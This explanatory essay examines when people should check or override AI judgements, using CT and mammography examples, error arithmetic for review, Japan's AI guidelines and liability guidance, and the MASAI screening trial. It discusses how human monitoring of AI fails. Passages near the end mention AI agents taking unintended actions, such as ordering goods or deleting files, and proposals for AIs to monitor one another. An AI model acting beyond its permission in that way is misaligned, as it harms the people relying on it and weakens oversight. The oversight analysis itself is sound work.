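# When a human should check or override an AI's judgement

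## What human intervention is, and when a check reduces errors

Human intervention means that a person decides whether, or how, an AI system's judgement counts. The person may step in before, while or after the judgement takes effect. AI systems now read scans, renew prescriptions, score borrowers and steer cars, and whoever runs them has to decide in advance which judgements a human will check and who may overrule them. Some governments have published guidance on that choice. Japan's AI Utilization Guidelines of 2019, for example, list criteria such as the AI's reliability compared with a human's.

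Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and the law firm DLA Piper notes that data protection law has long treated human intervention as a key safeguard when a machine makes decisions about an individual. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a check can fail, and it can also do harm when overseers introduce errors and biases of their own.

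### Where a person can act

Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department after a fall, and a tool that analyses head CT scans for fresh bleeding classifies the scan as normal. (Gaube and colleagues use such a tool as an example.) A person could act on that result at several points.

The hospital could use prior review, where a radiologist approves every reading before anyone relies on it. Or it could use deferral, where the tool settles the clear scans and passes the doubtful ones to the radiologist. In live monitoring, someone watches the output as it arrives and can stop the tool. This suits a continuous process better than a single scan. Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of a self-parking car whose driver halts it while a group of preschoolers goes past. Later review takes place after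 the patient has gone home. A senior radiologist could re-read a sample of last week's normal scans, or the patient or a family doctor could appeal by asking for a second look.

Which of these a hospital picks affects which patients benefit. Prior review can save the patient whose scan is under review, while an audit of last week's scans mostly helps future patients, by showing that the tool needs retraining or shouldn't be used for some groups. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection watchdog for EU institutions, regards the moment before an output takes effect as the most consequential. Appeals are particularly weak here because a patient with a "normal" result has no reason to dispute it, whereas a rejected loan applicant knows at once that the decision went against them.

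Deferral only works if the system flags the right cases. EDPS lists "systems will hand over unusual cases" as a common flawed assumption about oversight, because even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers gave it a way to pass the case to a person.

Herrmann's classification of the ways a person can intervene includes rejecting the reading, changing it, and altering a threshold for one case. An override replaces the AI's judgement with a different one, and reviewers do not always have the authority to do this. According to EDPS, when the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its External Advisory Group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it. Such a review is nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but has no real chance of changing the result.

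Engineers describe these choices with an older scale of ten levels of automation, from a machine that gives no help to one that acts alone. At the levels between, the machine may suggest an action, wait for approval, or go ahead unless a person vetoes it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) let designers set the level separately for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The CT tool might do nearly all the analysis and have no part in discharging the patient. They also argued that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it. A radiologist who checks a machine's reading has a different job from one who reads the scan without help, and may do it worse.

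### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not detect it, and a commission error when they follow the machine's wrong advice. A scan wrongly classed as normal can lead to an omission error, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says the bias is reportedly strongest when a machine classes a case as normal.

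*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in mammography. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers had simulated the AI, so these percentages do not carry over directly to clinics with a real one.

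Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is the more accurate one. Herrmann discusses the state of mind behind it as "under-trust", meaning trust that is lower than the AI's reliability warrants, and points out that it creates extra work and lowers the combined performance of person and machine.

### The arithmetic of a check

Both tendencies fit into a short sum. Let the AI err in a share *p* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors and also spoils a share *o* of the right answers, by overriding them wrongly. Automation bias lowers *d*; algorithm aversion raises *o*. A check lowers the number of errors only if

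*p·d* > (1 − *p*)·*o*

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the calculation. The tool has classed 1,000 scans as normal, and a reviewer catches 60% of the tool's errors.

| AI's error rate (*p*) | Right answers spoiled (*o*) | Errors before the check | Corrected | Added | Errors after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 5% | 4% | 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
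| 1% | 2% | 10 | 6 | about 20 | about 24 |

The reviewer is equally good in the first and last rows, but the check goes from helpful to harmful because the AI has improved. In the last row, the reviewer has 990 right answers to spoil and only 10 errors to catch. Rearranging the condition gives *p* > *o*/(*d* + *o*), and the threshold for this reviewer is an error rate of about 3.2%. Below that rate, the check adds errors.

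The mammography experiment provides real values for *p*, *d* and *o*. The AI was wrong on 12 of the 40 later mammograms, so *p* was 30%, and the readers' ratings supply *d* and *o* directly. Per 1,000 such readings, the AI's suggestions alone would produce 300 errors. Inexperienced readers would end up with about 383 and very experienced ones with about 287. So even with an AI this inaccurate, the inexperienced readers added errors, and the very experienced ones barely reduced them. I would not rely on the exact totals, because the AI system was simulated, but they show that the harmful cases in the table can occur with real readers.

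*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses a more optimistic calculation, which treats a human and an AI as two parallel safeguards that fail only when both miss the same hazard. Applied to the first row of the table, this method counts only the 20 errors that both the tool and the reviewer miss. It leaves out the other 19, which are correct answers that the reviewer changed to wrong ones. Leaving them out is reasonable when a false alarm does almost no harm, as may be the case when someone scans a laboratory for hazards, but the method is a poor guide when an override can send a patient to surgery.

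The table also has a weakness, because it holds *d* and *o* fixed while the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, and *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises older research in which operators verified less as a system's failure rate dropped. In the user study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), several participants checked an AI agent's work more carefully after a visible failure, but the effect seemed short-lived. So *d* probably falls as the AI gets better. But *o* may fall too, since a reviewer who approves everything introduces no errors. If both fell to zero, review would still cost money but would neither prevent errors nor add them.

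An organisation also cannot find out *d* by asking its reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned review screen helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. To measure *d* and *o*, an organisation needs to test reviewers on cases where the right answer is already known.

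Even a justified correction can go wrong later. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) followed clinical AI systems through successive steps of a case and compared ways of responding to their first error. Structured corrections resolved 67% to 79% of those errors, depending on the source of the cases, while bare rejections resolved 16% to 32%. But new potential harm followed 28% to 33% of the structured corrections and 16% to 25% of the bare rejections, so a hospital that counted only resolved errors would overrate its reviewers.

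So far every error has weighed the same. With the scans that is plainly false, since a missed bleed can kill and a false alarm may cost a healthy patient no more than a second scan. Write *M* for the harm of an AI error that goes uncorrected, *S* for the harm of a spoiled right answer, *c* for the cost of the reviewer's time on each case, and *w* for the harm of making each patient wait. The check is then worth having if

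*p·d·M* > (1 − *p*)·*o·S* + *c* + *w*

If a missed bleed is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer checking the tool with a 1% error rate prevents harm equal to 60 false alarms per 1,000 scans and causes harm equal to about 20. The check that looked harmful earlier is then worth keeping, provided that the combined burden of time and delay per scan is less than about a twenty-fifth of the harm of a false alarm. When treatment is urgent, *w* alone can exceed that limit.

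*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on a calculation of this kind. The prompt counted a lookup as 3 minutes of work and an escaped error as 10 hours, so checking every line of a draft was worthwhile when the error rate was above 4.5%. The reviewer mostly checked everything or nothing, and switched close to that rate. The experiment did not involve people, and the reviewer was given the error rate, which a hospital would have to find out.

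A person may be owed a human decision whatever the error rate, because of what is at stake for them or because they have a right to put their case to someone who can answer. No choice of weights captures this. The checklist from EDPS (2026) ties the strictness of oversight to the risk for individuals and society, and a risk to someone's rights remains even if the machine is usually correct.

### Passing on only the doubtful cases

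The sum above compares checking everything with checking nothing. Deferral lies between the two, and the classic rule for it comes from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule counts an error as a loss of 1 and passing a case on as a loss of *c*, which is now a fraction of the loss from an error. If the machine answers, the expected loss is its chance of being wrong, so it should pass the case on when that chance exceeds *c*. In the example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), *c* is 0.2 and there are two possible answers, so the machine answers only when one of them has a probability above 0.8. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96.

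Deferral, in which the tool passes its least certain cases to a reviewer, can reduce errors even when reviewing every case would increase them. For example, a tool might err on 1% of 1,000 scans, with 6 of the 10 errors among its 100 least certain readings. If the reviewer in the table checks only those 100, they correct between 3 and 4 errors and change about 2 right answers to wrong ones. The total falls from 10 errors to about 8, whereas reviewing every scan would have raised it to 24. The reviewer is no more accurate than before, but 6% of the readings they check are wrong, compared with 1% of all the scans.

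But Chow's *c* doesn't separate the reviewer's mistakes from the time review takes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) explicitly assumes that human reviewers always label correctly, so it only has to account for their time. If reviewers can make mistakes, the earlier condition implies that a case should go to a reviewer when the AI's chance of error exceeds (*o* + *k*)/(*d* + *o*), where *k* is the burden of time and delay relative to the harm of an error. For a perfect reviewer, this reduces to Chow's rule. With *d* at 60% and *o* at 2%, as in the table, and *k* at 1%, the threshold is about 4.8%, nearly five times what it would be for a perfect reviewer.

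Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the model cannot reliably tell the answers apart, from novel ones, which are too unlike its training data. A model can be confidently wrong about a novel case, so a confidence threshold may miss it, and catching it may take a separate test of how unfamiliar the case is.

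How well a system separates its errors from its correct answers can matter more than its overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

Whether a check reduces errors also depends on what the reviewer sees. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people reviewed 122 items on which the AI had low confidence. The AI had been wrong on 76 of them, so the selection worked. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the items the AI had got right, but only by 5.3 points on the items it had got wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant.

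### Choosing which part of a judgement to check

Chow's rule passes either a whole case to a human or none of it. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) breaks a case into factors and works out which of them a human should assess, using the AI's scores for the rest. In the simplest version of the paper's rule, the value of asking a human about a factor is how strongly the part of the human's view that the AI doesn't already predict bears on the outcome, multiplied by how much that part varies from case to case.

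Large disagreement between humans and an AI doesn't always call for a human check. If the AI scores every paper two points too high but otherwise matches human opinion, subtracting two points from each score fixes the error. Human checks can add much more when the AI gives every paper nearly the same score, because those scores barely distinguish one paper from another.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on peer review, using 3,408 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2019 and 2021. They divided a review into ten aspects, had three language models score each one, and tried to predict the reviewers' average score. The models did badly by themselves. GPT-5-mini, for example, recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. A statistical model fitted to GPT-5-mini's aspect scores missed the reviewers' average by about 0.70 points on a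 ten-point scale. Adding human views on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, compared with 0.481 for human views on all ten. For the other two language models, the error with human views on three aspects was within 0.013 points of the error with human views on all ten.

The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. A fixed checklist of those three therefore did equally well, and the experiment gives no evidence that choosing aspects separately for each paper helps. The rule was still useful for finding the checklist, since choosing two aspects by predicted disagreement between AI and human gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger.

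No reviewer worked under this rule. A language model extracted the "human views" from old reviews, and the scores to predict came from those same reviews, which inflates the result. When the researchers took the views from one reviewer and the scores to predict from the others, human views on three aspects still closed 88.7% to 94.5% of the gap between the AI's scores alone and the AI's scores combined with all ten human views. These figures measure agreement with past reviewers, whose decisions may have been wrong.

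The rule never selected ethics and societal impact. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, so the human signal hardly varied, and a criterion based on variation gives such a factor almost no value, however serious the rare case may be. Tan and colleagues recommend that the body in charge name such factors in advance and always have a human assess them. In their data, doing this for ethics added one question per paper and changed the prediction error by at most 0.0071 points.

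## Japan's list of criteria for human intervention

Whether a human check is worth having depends on the AI, the reviewer and the person whose case it is. In 2019 the Conference toward AI Network Society (AIネットワーク社会推進会議), a body under Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, listed factors to consider. On 9 August it published the AI Utilization Guidelines, *ＡＩ利活用ガイドライン* (2019), which set out ten principles for users of AI, and an explanatory annex, *ＡＩ利活用原則の各論点に対する詳説* (2019), which contains the list.

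Neither document is binding. The Conference calls its principles soft law and notes that nobody should apply the guidelines to the letter. The guidelines list steps the Conference expects AI users to take voluntarily.

### The five criteria

The Conference addresses companies that provide AI services and organisations that use AI in their work, such as hospitals and public offices. It expects them to have a person decide whether, or how, to use an AI's judgement where this is "necessary and possible". If a check is necessary but impossible, this clause does not apply. The annex's safety principle covers some of these cases through fail-safe design, such as a care robot whose control unit includes a system, separate from the AI, that only carries out emergency stops.

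The Conference offers five example criteria that an organisation can use to decide whether a person is needed. The annex illustrates only one of them, so the medical cases below are invented.

**Interests and wishes.** An organisation should consider what kinds of rights and interests the judgement affects, and what the affected people want. The stakes are higher for a tool that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, which can delay a cancer diagnosis, than for one that suggests appointment times, which can at worst waste an afternoon. People may want different things even when the stakes are the same. One patient with a suspicious mole may want a dermatologist to confirm the result, while another would rather have an answer right away.

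The Conference's phrase "end users and others" is loose. Under the guidelines' definitions, the end user of a hospital's AI is the hospital, and the patient is a "third party". But in a worked example about predicting crime from video, the annex uses "end users" for the people the prediction affects, so the Conference probably meant to include patients too.

**Reliability.** The Conference asks how reliable the AI's judgement is, and whether it is better or worse than a human's. If a tool misreads 1 in 100 wrist X-rays and the doctor on duty misreads 5, this criterion counts against having that doctor check the tool. But a less accurate doctor can still be a useful checker if they fail on different cases and overrule the tool only when they are sure. Suppose the tool makes 10 errors in 1,000 X-rays, and the doctor corrects 5 of them but changes 2 right answers to wrong ones. The total falls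 to 7, although the doctor alone would have made 50 errors.

One criterion is how much time a person needs to make the judgement. A pathologist can look at a biopsy slide again the next morning, but a ventilator makes adjustments between two breaths, too quickly for anyone to review each one.

The organisation should also consider the **ability** it can expect of the person who judges. A cardiologist can check a tool's reading of a rare heart rhythm, but a trainee in their first week may only be able to sign it off without checking it. Experience also made a large difference in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

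**Need for protection.** The remaining criterion is hard to translate, but it means roughly how far the matter under judgement calls for protection. The annex contrasts a person handling individual applications with an AI handling applications in bulk, but the Conference does not explain the contrast. It probably means that a person should handle a request with its own particular circumstances, while a machine can process thousands of similar ones. In a hospital, a doctor would handle a request for a drug outside its approved use, and a machine could send out ten thousand flu vaccination invitations. But volume is a poor guide to how much protection someone needs. Being one of many does not help a patient whom the system wrongly leaves out, and a fault in a bulk process can affect the whole batch.

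### Three conditions from the fairness principle

The annex gives three more examples under the heading of fairness. A person may need to step in when the future is hard to predict statistically, when the decision needs reasons that people can accept, or when discrimination based on race, creed or sex is foreseeable, for instance because the training data contain social bias against minorities.

The Conference illustrates the condition about prediction with personnel management, where an employee's ability and productivity change over time and a system cannot use information that nobody recorded. The missing information is the stronger reason to involve a human, because a human may also be unable to predict an uncertain outcome. For example, a doctor who wonders whether a patient will keep up physiotherapy can ask who is at home to help, which is information that a model trained on hospital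 records does not have.

The need for reasons does not depend on how often the AI is wrong. In the annex's example, an employer should be able to explain an evaluation to the employee. A patient who loses a place on a transplant list has at least as strong a claim to an explanation. The annex makes a related point about profiling and cites Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, on final decisions made by automated processing alone.

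The discrimination condition is the least secure of the three. The annex warns that the people who label training data can pass their own bias on to the system. If a tool learned from a hospital's past decisions to underrate pain in some group of patients, the doctors who made those decisions are unlikely to notice. A reviewer helps only if they don't share the bias, or if the hospital gives them figures that reveal it, such as error rates for each group.

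### Keeping the reviewer able to disagree

An organisation can meet all of these criteria and still have a reviewer who approves everything. The Conference warns that even where a human ought to make the final judgement, a time may come when nobody can expect that human to disagree with the AI. One likely cause is automation bias. Another is fear of blame, since a doctor who overrules the tool and is wrong has more to explain than one who went along with it.

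The Conference proposes specifying in advance which points the person must judge, with the help of explanations from an AI that can provide them. A hospital using a CT tool, for example, might not let the radiologist approve a normal result with just a click. The radiologist would first have to answer whether the image is sharp enough, whether the patient takes blood thinners, and whether the scan shows anything the tool was not built to detect.

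The peer-review study by Tan and colleagues offers some indirect support for this. It suggests that a short list, fixed beforehand, can capture most of what people add. But Tan and colleagues did not test whether such a list makes reviewers more willing to disagree with an AI, as the Conference hopes it will.

According to the annex, making a model interpretable generally makes it somewhat less accurate, and technical methods of explanation cost money to build and verify. A hospital that chose a more explainable tool to help its reviewers could also give them more errors to catch.

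A footnote in the annex adds two technical measures. The organisation can have another AI double-check the judgement, or it can alter the inputs slightly and see how the AI behaves. If a small change in a scan's brightness changes the AI's reading from "normal" to "bleed", the original result deserves little trust.

The Conference wants organisations to publish a policy on their use of AI when the AI's judgements directly affect people. It does not necessarily ask for one when the AI only drafts a decision and the organisation has ensured that a human makes the final judgement in substance, though it still considers voluntary publication desirable. If an organisation wrongly counts a nominal review as human judgement, patients go without real human judgement and may also not know that an AI was involved.

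### Transferring control to a person

Separate clauses cover AI that works through actuators, the parts that move or change something physical. If a human is meant to take over under certain conditions, it must be clear in advance who is responsible before, during and after the transfer. The Conference words this as a necessity, while most of its other clauses only describe what it expects. It also expects providers to explain the conditions and method of transfer beforehand and to take precautions such as training. Consumers should learn how responsibility is divided and acquire the skills they will need.

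The annex gives automated driving as an example of when to explain such conditions, but the clauses also suit medical devices. An infusion pump, for example, might adjust a sedative automatically and pass control to a nurse if the patient's blood pressure falls below a set limit. The hospital and the manufacturer would have to agree who is responsible for the dose after the alarm sounds but before the nurse reaches the pump.

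But the clauses set no minimum time for the transfer. If the nurse needs 40 seconds to reach the pump and the patient has 20, a clear division of responsibility only establishes whom to blame, and training won't help much either. The annex lists time among its five criteria, so a hospital applying both passages would measure how long the nurse takes to reach the pump before assigning the nurse any responsibility.

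### No weights and no thresholds

Most of the criteria correspond to quantities in the arithmetic of a check. The interests at stake determine how much harm is done by missing an error or spoiling a right answer. The AI's reliability gives its error rate. The reviewer's ability affects how many errors they correct and how many right answers they spoil, and the time they need adds the harm of waiting. Unlike the arithmetic, the list does not combine these quantities, since it has no weights, thresholds or rule for criteria that conflict.

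A hospital might use an AI tool to read CT scans at night, when only a junior doctor is on duty. The high stakes are a reason to have the junior check the tool's results, while the junior's inexperience and the need for speed are reasons not to. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scans the tool classed as normal contain a bleed, and that the junior finds 15 of them and raises 38 false alarms. If a missed bleed is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the check prevents harm equal to 150 false alarms and causes 38. If it is only twice as bad, the check prevents harm equal to 30 false alarms and still causes 38. Two hospitals that weigh a missed bleed differently could therefore consult all five criteria in good faith and adopt opposite rules.

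The Conference recognises that its aims can conflict. Its chart of trade-offs includes those between accuracy and privacy and between explainability and cost, but none involving human judgement.

There is a good case for leaving the criteria's weights open. No single value of the ratio that decides the CT example would also suit a loan application or a self-driving car. Similarly, the Conference wants users to choose the principles that matter in their field and decide which measures to take, and how far, because AI has so many purposes. It does ask them to set one threshold in advance, a standard of accuracy based on the scale and frequency of possible rights violations, the state of the technology and the cost of keeping the system accurate. If accuracy falls below that standard, the same clause prescribes retraining the AI but not adding a reviewer in the meantime.

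The weakness is that each user makes this choice, rather than the sector as a whole. A hospital pays for the reviewer's time, but the patient suffers if a bleed is missed, so the hospital has a reason to undervalue checks. A medical society or a regulator could set the ratio for every hospital while still allowing for differences between fields.

Reliability and patients' wishes can also conflict, since some patients will want a doctor to decide even when the tool makes fewer mistakes. Critics who regard algorithm aversion as a simple error would discount that wish, because honouring it means more missed bleeds and may make other patients wait longer for the same doctor. The annex offers a partial reply. It suggests regarding AI as a support for human activity, on the premise that people and machines differ in nature, and it treats the need for convincing reasons as separate from accuracy.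 This is persuasive in the case of a patient who has been refused a treatment and needs someone to argue with, but much less so in the case of an unconscious patient with a possible bleed, who needs the right answer quickly.

### What remains in the AI Guidelines for Business

In April 2024 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) merged the 2019 guidelines and two other sets into the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which replaced all three. Version 1.2, published on 31 March 2026, is still voluntary.

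The document's main text does not include the five criteria. It covers aims and principles and leaves methods to an appendix, so the omission does not necessarily mean that the ministries rejected the list. The main text instead sets out a general risk-based approach, in which the effort put into safeguards should match the severity and probability of harm.

The ministries now cover human intervention mainly under fairness, where they ask businesses to consider timely intervention by people instead of letting AI decide alone. Under safety, they want humans to be able to control an AI as necessary, depending on how serious and how likely a violation of rights would be. This partly preserves the criterion about interests. The criteria about how reliable the AI is compared with a human, and about how much time a person needs, have no clear equivalent.

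The condition about convincing reasons has fared better. A business that uses an AI's output to help evaluate a particular person should tell that person it is doing so, have a human make a reasonable judgement, and give an explanation if asked.

The ministries also name automation bias, which the 2019 annex described without using the term. They propose training reviewers in what AI can and cannot do, and having them think through the grounds for an AI's judgement independently before approving it. The second remedy is more demanding than the 2019 questions because it covers the whole judgement. It is also harder for a hospital to verify that a radiologist thought independently than that the radiologist answered three questions. Neither set of guidelines calls for organisations to test their reviewers on cases with known answers.

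Version 1.2 of the guidelines adds definitions of AI agents, which perceive their environment and act autonomously towards a goal, and of physical AI, which senses its surroundings and acts on them "without human intervention". The main text has no separate criteria for when a person should approve an agent's action. The appendix, 総務省's *AI事業者ガイドライン 別添（付属資料）* (2026), describes very different situations. In one, a system highlights possible cancers during an endoscopy, and a doctor examines the image and decides. In another, an AI travel agent checks for seats, chooses a flight and confirms the booking in one sequence.

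The ministry warns that agents may take actions nobody intended, such as ordering goods or deleting files. A footnote adds that human monitoring alone may well not keep up with fast interactions between AI systems as agents become more autonomous. It suggests looking into ways for AI systems to monitor one another. In the terms used in 2019, checking every step would be necessary but no longer possible.

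Using another AI as a monitor extends the earlier idea of a double check and has the same limitation, because two systems with similar training may miss the same errors. People can also still check some of the actions of a fast agent. An agent can search for flights at its own pace and still wait for a person's approval before it pays, and it can do the same before deleting files. The guidelines would be more useful if they identified actions that can wait for approval.

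### Assisting a person or taking a person's place

The AI Guidelines for Business are voluntary, but courts still have to decide who pays when an AI contributes to an injury. In April 2026, METI published *ＡＩ利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き*, a guide to applying existing civil liability law to AI. It concentrates on tort, the law of harm outside contracts, and creates no new rules. Following the guidelines does not by itself disprove negligence, though a business that analysed its risks and took reasonable precautions is in a better position.

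METI distinguishes two ways of using AI. Assisting AI only supports a person's judgement and is meant to leave the final judgement or action to a person. METI believes most AI today is used this way. Relied-on AI takes over all or part of the person's judgement or action, so nobody has to make a final decision in each case.

In some uses, AI must only assist a human's judgement, not replace it. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gives three grounds for this: the AI may not really replicate the human's judgement, regulation may require a human to decide, or the output may carry a hidden risk to other people's rights that a human needs to assess.

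Users of assisting AI are legally required to take the care that the situation demands. Relying on the AI's output does not, in principle, raise or lower that standard. A doctor who overlooks a bleed could not defend the mistake by saying that the tool had classed the scan as normal. This may change, as METI records a comment from its study group that the effect of highly accurate AI on the duty of care needs to be examined.

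Where a user can't see the risk by looking at the output, METI considers that care may mean gathering information beforehand and putting safeguards in place. The duty therefore does not always require examining each output.

Makers of assisting AI face less liability, because they can expect the user to catch errors. METI cites a 2018 Fukushima District Court judgment about a driver who followed a navigation system down a narrow road, where overhanging trees scratched the car. The court rejected the claim against the manufacturers because the driver was best placed to judge the road, and the screen and manual contained warnings to go by actual conditions. Makers still have to explain a product's limits clearly and sometimes build in protection, but the rule gives them a reason to present a product as only an aid, even if they know that busy users will approve whatever it produces.

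With relied-on AI, there may be no final human act to examine, so METI draws on rulings about cash machines, which pay out without a clerk. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld a clause protecting a bank that had paid an unauthorised person who used a genuine card and the correct code, unless there were special circumstances, such as poor management of the codes. In 2003 it held that a bank is free of fault only if it took care, in designing and running the whole withdrawal system, to prevent unauthorised payments as far as possible. These were not tort cases, but METI considers their reasoning applicable to AI. A court would ask whether the user built the AI into a sound process and ran it in a way that reasonably reduced the risk of harm.

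The duty is therefore to check the process rather than each case. A factory that relied on an AI to inspect parts, one of METI's possible examples, would not need a person to approve each part. It would presumably have to show that it tested the system, sampled its results and responded when errors increased, which amounts to reviewing the AI's work afterwards.

This treatment applies only where it was reasonable to entrust the judgement to the AI, and METI expects disputes to centre on that question. The 2019 criterion of reliability therefore has a legal consequence that the guidelines never gave it. A hospital also cannot drop a check merely because its own figures show that reviewers add errors. If regulation requires a doctor to make the final judgement, the tool remains assisting AI however accurate it becomes, and the hospital can only improve the doctor's check.

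## Breast screening: which scans still need two radiologists

To compare an AI's reliability with a human's, as Japan's list recommends, an organisation needs many cases with known answers, which breast screening provides. Screening programmes regularly invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each one.

In Germany, the two radiologists read each scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests such as ultrasound. In the part of southern Sweden where researchers ran the first randomised trial of AI in screening, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment.

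A second reading modestly increases the number of cancers found. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for roughly every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries also lack the staff for double reading. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30%, though Google develops a screening AI and so has an interest in the matter. Screening programmes therefore want to know which scans need a second radiologist, and whether some need a radiologist at all.

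### What later cancers reveal

A national screening programme collects many thousands of similar scans, few of which show cancer. In the German study described below, doctors diagnosed 6.2 breast cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a single clinic would struggle to tell a good reader from a slightly worse one, but a national programme has enough cases to do so. Its staff can also find out about some mistakes, because a cancer that the readers missed may cause a lump months later and be recorded in a cancer registry.

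Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 8 of them have breast cancer. The radiologists recall 25 women, of whom 6 have cancer, so the **recall rate** is 2.5%. **Sensitivity** is the share of women with cancer whose cancer the screening finds, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. **Specificity** is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists don't recall, here 973 out of 992, or about 98%. The other two women with cancer get a normal result. If doctors diagnose their cancers before the next screening round, these count as **interval cancers**. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so researchers treat their rate as a central measure of how well screening works.

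Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37. The other 82 scans looked normal even in hindsight, so not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake.

Follow-up also can't reveal overdiagnosis, which is finding a cancer that would never have troubled the woman. Once she has been treated, nobody can tell whether she needed treatment. Overdiagnosis is a particular concern with in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. An AI that found many cancers that would never have caused trouble would raise both the detection rate and the measured sensitivity while exposing women to harm from unnecessary treatment.

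### The Swedish trial: one reader or two

In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so the AI never cleared or recalled anyone by itself.

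The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system could also mark suspicious spots, but the radiologists first read the scan without the marks. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. Just under 1% of scans got no score, and those got ordinary double reading.

The interim analysis by Lång and colleagues covered about 80,000 women. In the AI group, the cancers were very unevenly spread across the scores:

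| Risk score | Radiologists | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | one | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Only about 7% of scans scored 10, so the radiologists made 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (46,345 compared with 83,231). They still found more cancers in the AI group (244 compared with 203). They recalled 861 women in the AI group and 817 in the control group, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both.

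The interval cancers took longer to count, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported them in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. That narrowly meets the researchers' standard, but it doesn't establish the claim in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* that AI support "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

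Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, over the whole trial, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and ordinary double reading found 5.0. Screening therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, in which case those women were diagnosed earlier. Others may be overdiagnosed, and the interim analysis counted 60 in situ cancers with AI support and 38 without it.

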